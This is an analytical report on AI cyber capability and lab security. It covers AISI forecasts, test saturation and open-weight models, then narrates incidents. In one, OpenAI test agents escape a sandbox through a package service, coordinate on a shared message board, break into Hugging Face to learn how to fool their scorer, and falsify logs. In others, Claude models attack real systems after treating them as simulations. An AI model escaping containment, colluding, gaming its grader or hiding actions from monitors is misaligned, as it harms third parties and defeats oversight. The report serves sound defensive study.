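The laboratory would therefore have changed its forecast almost ninefold between November and February, before much construction had taken place. The February figure is uncertain. Depending on which single model is left out of the calculation, the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which means growth of between 147 and 440 times over 36 months. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and progress could slow down or speed up.

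This forecast can help designers choose which kinds of protection to build in, but it is too imprecise to set specifications such as wall thickness. A filter that blocks today's methods of theft may be useless by the time the facility opens, whereas a physical cap on outgoing data will still work. The forecast also helps to decide how often to test. US nuclear plants face a mock attack every three years. If the faster trend holds, the length of tasks AI can complete would increase 200-fold in that time. With a test every three months, it would increase about 1.6-fold between tests.

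### Why longer tasks don't guarantee a break-in

A 200-fold increase in task length does not make an attacker 200 times as likely to succeed. The isolated challenges contain weaknesses for the model to find, but a well-built site may not have a usable one. Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI, which can fail at jobs people do quickly and easily complete others that take people hours.

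The largest difference is that most tests have no penalty for failure. In AISI's early ranges, a model could set off every alarm and carry on. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one per try. If defenders notice the first failure and shut the model out, the attack succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. If nobody is watching and the same model gets up to three independent tries at each stage, the attack succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

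GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for a security team to investigate an alarm and disconnect machines. But a team that checks alarms only on weekday mornings could miss the whole attack. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had some automated protection but nobody to respond, so it could not measure how much a good security team would have helped.

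Other limits make the tests underestimate attackers. For each task it uses to calculate time horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run at Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. On the earlier ranges, models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million. A serious attacker would probably also use better supporting software, a larger budget and a person to steer the model, each of which Zorz says could improve on the Zero Energy results.

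### Tests that become too easy

Once the best models solve nearly all of a test, it is saturated and can no longer measure their improvement. By May 2026, the tasks used to calculate the time horizons were saturated. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

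The estimates also rest on few human timings. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, so the evidence about length is weakest for the tasks that matter most for judging the newest models.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures, gives an example of what a saturated test can hide. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 per cent. The model may have met some of the older flaws in its training data, or the new ones may simply be harder. In either case, the perfect score was a poor guide to how it would handle flaws that had only just come to light.

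Saturation is a problem for a laboratory that waits for a signpost before it strengthens its defences, because a score of 100 per cent does not show how long ago a model passed the danger point. The laboratory therefore needs a harder test ready before models saturate the current one. This is difficult when a test such as Zero Energy takes five months to build and is solved by the first models capable of it. Tests can also become unavailable. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident in which agents acted against real people, and resumed most of them around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

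Models also sometimes break the rules of a test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used forbidden actions or unintended shortcuts in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's runs. Counting those runs as successes would overstate the skill a task was meant to measure. But real attackers don't follow rules, so a shortcut that works may be useful evidence about the defences.

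### When strong models become freely available

AISI's best scores come from models that most attackers can't use without safeguards. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

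A newer result suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June. The two did about equally well on three ranges with stronger security than the early ones, though neither completed the hardest. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

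If the same gap applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. A laboratory can use that interval as a warning period. The SL5 draft calls for laboratories to be able to switch on full protection within six months, which is about as long as the interval, so there would be little room for delay. The warning applies only to attackers who depend on open-weight models. A state with its own models, or a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards, could act sooner.

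Open-weight models may also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in The Last Ones, so a successful attack with it could cost much more than $1.19.

### The claim about classified systems

The most alarming account of an AI model's abilities comes from a politician, not a published test. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. The hearing was mainly about innovation and affordability. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists witnesses from a trade association and three policy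 organisations, but none from the NSA or Anthropic.

An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive systems and that it had identified some flaws within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

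Irregular's elite challenges illustrate that finding a flaw can be very different from breaking into a system. SecurityWeek's account doesn't name the systems or report how many attempts were made, what access the model started with, what help it had from people, or whether anyone was defending. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so the testers presumably gave the model access. If so, the exercise is evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold, but provides little evidence about whether isolation would keep an outsider away from a laboratory's weights.

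More than 100 cybersecurity specialists separately asked the US government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, restricting one company's models would not protect the classified systems, because other models could find many of the same flaws.

A laboratory setting its security budget should give Warner's statement much less weight than the Zero Energy results, which include the starting position, the number of attempts and the test's known weaknesses. The statement is still a good reason for a laboratory to stop assuming that its isolated network is secure and have a current model examine it while the network's security team is on duty.

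## Incidents in which AI models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. These systems belonged to working companies with staff, customers and alarms, whereas the networks in AISI's tests were imitations.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, so the sandbox was the main barrier between the agents and outside systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the sandbox's controls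 were meant to prevent unauthorised outside connections, keep models away from forbidden destinations and let staff trace what a model did on the network.

The first signs of trouble came two months before the break-in.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
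| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
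| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Four of OpenAI's assumptions failed along the way.

### That a support service was not a way out

The agents had no direct connection to the internet, so OpenAI supplied the software packages they needed through an internal service that could download packages for them. This was a sensible precaution against careless connections, because no agent had to contact a public website itself, but it gave poor protection against an attacker who could find flaws in the service and make it fetch other things.

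OpenAI kept relying on the service after it had failed once. In early July, staff took it offline, closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and withdrew a login that many agents shared. They then put the rebuilt service back into use. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The agents later found more flaws in the service that nobody had known about. OpenAI removed the service from that environment only after the Hugging Face break-in.

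The same service also carried the agents' messages to one another and held powerful credentials. Its weaknesses therefore undermined both the barrier that isolated the sandbox and the barriers that isolated the agents from one another, which made this a common-cause failure. The owner of an isolated system can look for this problem by listing everything the system is allowed to contact, and then everything those contacts can reach. If the assumed attacker can find zero-days, any permitted contact with its own internet connection counts as a way out.

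### That separate runs could not cooperate

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they studied the incident at OpenAI's offices.

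Agents had begun leaving messages for each other before the July test. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI later trained the research model while such notes were accumulating, and found that serious cases of unauthorised sharing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model. Rebuilding the service in July deleted the old messages, but the model still tended to write new ones. Within hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined.

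Cooperation seems to have made the agents much more dangerous. One agent found working logins for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the rest. When another showed that a method of attack worked, hundreds adopted it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time to work. Nobody has tested this by comparing the group with an equal number of agents kept apart. The agents also got in each other's way, and much of their coordination may have been wasted.

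Working together also made the agents less restrained. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved the attack. A few agents refused to take part, but among 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

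Counting attackers, already a problem for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is harder with AI agents, because OpenAI's agents began the test separately and became something like a group within a few hours. A threat model for AI agents should therefore assume that any agents able to write to the same place can act together.

### That an early alert was routine

Forty-six days passed between the agents' first internet access and the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. The clearest chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They may have thought it normal for models to hack during a hacking test.

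On 5 July, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders of the response did not realise how important those messages were. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so that estimate is a better guide to how they would handle a repeat than a new kind of attack. More warning might not have helped, because the people who received the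 alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, knew which test was responsible.

### That human limits would slow an attacker

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The Decoder reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, an average of about five a minute. They went from access to one machine to administrative control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging.

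Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort through security alarms, and several signals together exposed the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the timing of the attack had delayed its response.

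During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it read more than 17,000 logged events, but the commercial models it tried first refused. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting real attack commands for analysis from an attacker who wanted to use them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. Wijk and colleagues had the same kind of problem at OpenAI until the company lifted the restriction for them. A laboratory or datacenter that expects to investigate attacks with AI should install a suitable model beforehand.

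OpenAI learned of its own role nine days after the break-in began. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

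The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets that OpenAI had stored in the cloud, including some that gave access to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI then blocked the test and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

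The agents were also far more persistent than most human attackers. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger computing budgets were more likely to join the message board.

The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the texts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

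This does not fit economic models of security, which assume that an attacker gives up once an attack costs more than it is worth. The agents did not pay for their own computing, and they kept going for as long as the test let them. A higher price per attempt would not have deterred them, although a smaller budget might have. Hugging Face also would not have foreseen the attack by asking who might want to steal its data, because few companies would think to list an AI model trying to find out how its test is scored.

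### Internet access left open, or given on purpose

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left internet access open, while the instructions told the models that they had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". It also acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

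The models still did considerable damage once they were outside the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying its users' data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the exercise, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

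Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic edited the records of the Mythos 5 run to make this evidence clearer and let the model continue from there. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

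Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, like the model, they treated the environment as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI's agents had written openly about their attempts to cheat, which makes reasoning monitors look more dependable than they would be against a model that first persuades itself that it is in a simulation.

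UK AISI had a third kind of incident, also in July and with Mythos 5. Its testers deliberately gave the model internet access, again with the safeguards off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

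| Case | How the models reached the internet | Whether they exceeded the defences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited flaws in a support service | Partly: some flaws were new, but staff had also missed clear warnings |
| Anthropic | A partner left the connection open | No: the barrier to the internet was missing |
| AISI | Testers provided the connection | No: little but the model's own restraint kept it within bounds |

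Only the OpenAI case is good evidence that a sandbox needs to resist stronger attackers than its designers expected. The Anthropic and AISI cases are evidence of what happens when a capable model meets no barrier. A better sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's incidents only if somebody had checked that it was closed. It would not have helped AISI, whose test needed the connection. Such a test needs a monitor that can stop the model when it leaves its permitted targets.

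### How far to trust the accounts

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies involved. Hugging Face's first account is the best check on OpenAI's, because Hugging Face published it before either company knew who the attacker was. The two companies' accounts fit together well, so the basic facts of the break-in do not depend on OpenAI's word alone.

The outside investigation had limited independence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the text notes any important removals. Their remit did not include assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, for most of the reading. They found errors in its work and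 could not rule out that it had misled them.

The records are open to some doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of them, agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran. The examples were small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to any laboratory that plans to catch misbehaving agents by reading their logs.

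Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the flaw specified in each task, so the agents had been given a limit. But without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge whether a clearer limit would have stopped them.

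All these models were also running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is reassuring for customers, but much less so for a laboratory that has to test models at full strength or for the victims of an attacker who has removed the safeguards.

There are too few cases to say how often such incidents happen. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of runs in which the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a company that does hundreds of thousands of such runs would expect several to be involved in incidents. The search also missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million records and found no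 others as serious. Laboratories that have not searched so widely may have incidents they don't know about.

### New threat models or old practice

OpenAI's main lesson is that organisations must change their threat models and stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds step by step. Defenders should expect groups of agents to find unknown flaws, try many routes at once and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each security goal, with AI red teams that test them continuously.

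A less dramatic reading is that OpenAI neglected rules that security staff have followed for decades. Many agents shared one login, and people ignored or misread alerts. The break-in at Hugging Face relied on logins that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Forlini takes OpenAI's report as clear evidence that the company's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI concedes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

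The events of June support the second reading. When agents took over the package service on 26 June, they used the shared login together with a new flaw, so separate logins with narrower rights would at least have made the takeover harder. The next day, staff could have prevented the Hugging Face incident by stopping a test they had already identified. Stopping it would have caused OpenAI some delay, but it would have worked however capable the agents were.

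The events of July favour OpenAI, because its repair on 5 and 6 July was competent ordinary practice. Staff withdrew the shared login, blocked the known flaw and told the software's developer about it. The agents escaped again within about a day of the restart. Fixing flaws one at a time works if attackers need weeks to find the next one, but these agents needed hours or days. The July escape is better evidence of a wrong assumption about attackers than the June takeover, because an attacker no stronger than expected would have been less likely to succeed in July.

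The agents entered Hugging Face with leaked logins and spread from one machine to several clusters in half a day, so the company's internal barriers can't have been very strong. OpenAI therefore overstates the result when it says the agents defeated "hardened production environments". Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, still failed against fully hardened targets.

The two readings also overlap, because an alert seems routine when the threat model doesn't cover the behaviour that triggered it. OpenAI's responders in June saw agents passing messages and using a support service to reach other systems, but they were watching for intruders, and these were their own models doing a hacking test. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. With a better threat model, the on-call staff would have known that this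 was an emergency.

The timeline suggests that a laboratory with a limited budget should first give on-call staff a clear duty to stop a suspicious test, which is cheap and helps against attackers of any strength. It should also start with separate logins and a check that the sandbox is really closed. But these measures are not enough. After the second escape, eleven days passed before an alert led OpenAI to the agents, and by then the break-in at Hugging Face was over. During that time, OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face only with a sandbox that had no route to the internet. Such a sandbox takes longer to build and has to be in place before the test begins.

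## Attacks from outside: what the public record shows

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but in other AI attacks, people chose the targets and kept what they stole. Much of the public evidence about attacks directed by people comes from Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models and publishes some of the cases.

### From one state campaign to lone attackers

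In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented espionage campaign in which an AI did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

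In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could supervise about 24 such attacks at once. The AI also slowed the group down by reporting stolen logins that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security testing tools, and Anthropic predicted that less skilled groups would soon be able to do the same.

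They did so within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

| Attacker | Scale | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Chose targets and adjusted automated workflows | Took email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from one government authority |
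| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Carried out some break-ins with AI help, while other work ran in their absence | Breached an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Thousands of organisations, many reached through a supplier | Set general goals | Stole data for extortion, over a terabyte in one case |
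| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations | Directed a team of AI agents | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal group | About 30 AI companies in four days | Chose targets and set the goal | Failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

In one ShinyHunters case, attackers went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

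The cases in the table are the most notable ones Anthropic found, not a representative sample, and they include only attackers who used Claude and got caught. None of the attacks used Anthropic's strongest models.

### Stronger states or more capable amateurs

Most of this evidence concerns weaker attackers who have become more capable. The French-speaking activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, then built a search engine for tens of millions of personal records. Anthropic's evidence suggests that small groups can now do as much work as used to require a large team. Its broader conclusion, that intent now distinguishes states from criminals more than sophistication does, goes too far because states have advantages besides hacking skill.

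Strong attackers have become faster. Defenders used to assume that once they could recognise an attacker's tools, the attacker would lose time building new ones. The Russian group's AI agents checked whether its tools had been detected and, if so, rebuilt them automatically. But Anthropic's cases can't show how much the best attackers have improved, since a state with capable models of its own has little need for Claude.

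The difference affects a security budget. The next table shows the expected cost of each protection, in millions of dollars, for the hypothetical laboratory from the decision models under two changes to its odds of facing each attacker.

| Effect of AI | Odds of criminal / state / stronger | Medium protection | High protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 25 / 5 | 14.2 | 19.0 |
| Half the criminals become as capable as states | 35 / 60 / 5 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
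| Every state becomes stronger than any state today | 70 / 0 / 30 | 26.7 | 27.7 |

If AI mainly makes criminals more capable, the laboratory should move up to high protection, which already works well against states. If AI mainly makes states more capable, the expected cost is even higher, but high protection is not worth its price because it fails 40 per cent of the time against the strongest attacker. The laboratory would then need a different kind of protection, such as a physical cap on outgoing data. The public record supports the first case more strongly, though it would probably look much the same if both were true.

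### Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since. But intruders have broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email systems.

The Russian-speaking criminals in the table tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model. They never got into Anthropic's systems, but they broke into a smaller AI vendor and stole its access keys for several companies' models. Such a key lets a thief run a model at the owner's expense, though it doesn't reveal the weights. It also helps hide the thief's identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

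In spring 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises a risk report by Anthropic. This access remained possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

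Press reports in April described unauthorised use of Mythos through a vendor, probably the same incident. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes the access to a chain of breaches at outside suppliers. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of effects beyond the vendor's system.

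The laboratory wrongly assumed that a supplier's staff and systems were as trustworthy as its own. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Securing the model's weights would not have stopped such a person from using the model, and someone who only wants help with an attack doesn't need a copy of them.

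### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can gain much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In their joint warning *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory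 names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

In its own published counts for May to July 2026, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Weight security protects only against attackers who need to reach the weights. In distillation, an attacker instead trains another model on the answers the company sells. Guards, vetted staff and isolated buildings don't prevent this, and a data cap tight enough to do so would also cut off paying customers.

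In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The originals' safeguards don't carry over to the copies, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous skills in hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

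Copying may not explain all of the Chinese companies' progress. Moonshot's latest open-weight model did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. But Mythos 5 is not open to the public, and by September Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil it. Moonshot may have learned from other models, made its own discoveries or copied Mythos 5 without Anthropic noticing.

Defences against copying limit who can use a model and how much its answers reveal. Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts and shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Stronger safeguards can push copiers towards easier targets. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's product because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. The US agencies suggest that companies could secretly alter the answers they give to suspected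 copiers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US plan to counter copying campaigns will worry Chinese laboratories.

Copying also reduces the benefit of guarding the weights of a model already on sale. The laboratory in the first economic example stood to lose $1 billion from a theft, and its best security budget was $61 million. If rivals could do $400 million of that damage by copying the model's answers, keeping thieves out would save at most $600 million, and the best budget would fall to $45 million. This doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because outsiders can't ask it questions.

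### What an absence of known thefts can show

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is reassuring only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose that before looking at the record, an owner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that a theft has only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, there are thefts in 200, and the public hears about 20 of them. The public hears nothing in the other 980 worlds, but thefts have happened in 180 of those, or 18.4 per cent. The clean record therefore lowers the owner's estimate only from 20 to 18.4 per cent.

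In general, if *p* is the owner's initial estimate and *d* is the chance that a theft becomes public, then

P(theft | no public report) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Estimate before looking | Estimate after finding no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 18.4 per cent |
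| 1 per cent | 20 per cent | 19.8 per cent |

Several thefts could easily stay hidden. If five had happened, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them.

Which row of the table applies depends on the thief. ShinyHunters affiliates threaten to publish what they have stolen unless the victim pays, so the victim finds out and the public often does too. Spies want their thefts to stay secret and, according to RAND, usually keep them secret for years. The lack of any publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore fairly good evidence that extortionists haven't taken any, but very weak evidence that states haven't.

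Laboratories can also fail to see what happens on their own systems. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting on Anthropic's feedback platforms turned off both the filters against biological weapons and the logs that would have shown they were off. The Next Web reports that users generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic later had one of its models search the users' side of these exchanges. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, along with a random sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This search is better evidence than a lack of reported misuse would be. But Anthropic said that discovering the problem with the setting made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

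Some attacks can be detected only in a long record of requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, and that it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

A laboratory can measure part of *d*. It could ask a red team to try to steal a dummy file as large as its real weights, without warning the security staff, and count how often the staff notice. If they miss nine attempts out of ten, never having detected a theft is weak evidence that none has occurred.

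### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws and fix them first. A laboratory can also use its newest model for months before outsiders get anything as good. If defenders fix flaws fast enough, better AI could leave attackers worse off.

Anthropic began testing this idea in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. AI can also catch attacks in progress, as it did at Hugging Face in July.

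Defenders have had much more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the Glasswing project. The ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, or 0.8 per cent. Anthropic had sent maintainers only about 2,500 of the findings, so that percentage understates how quickly they worked. Most of the rest were waiting for people to check them. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not explain the discrepancy.

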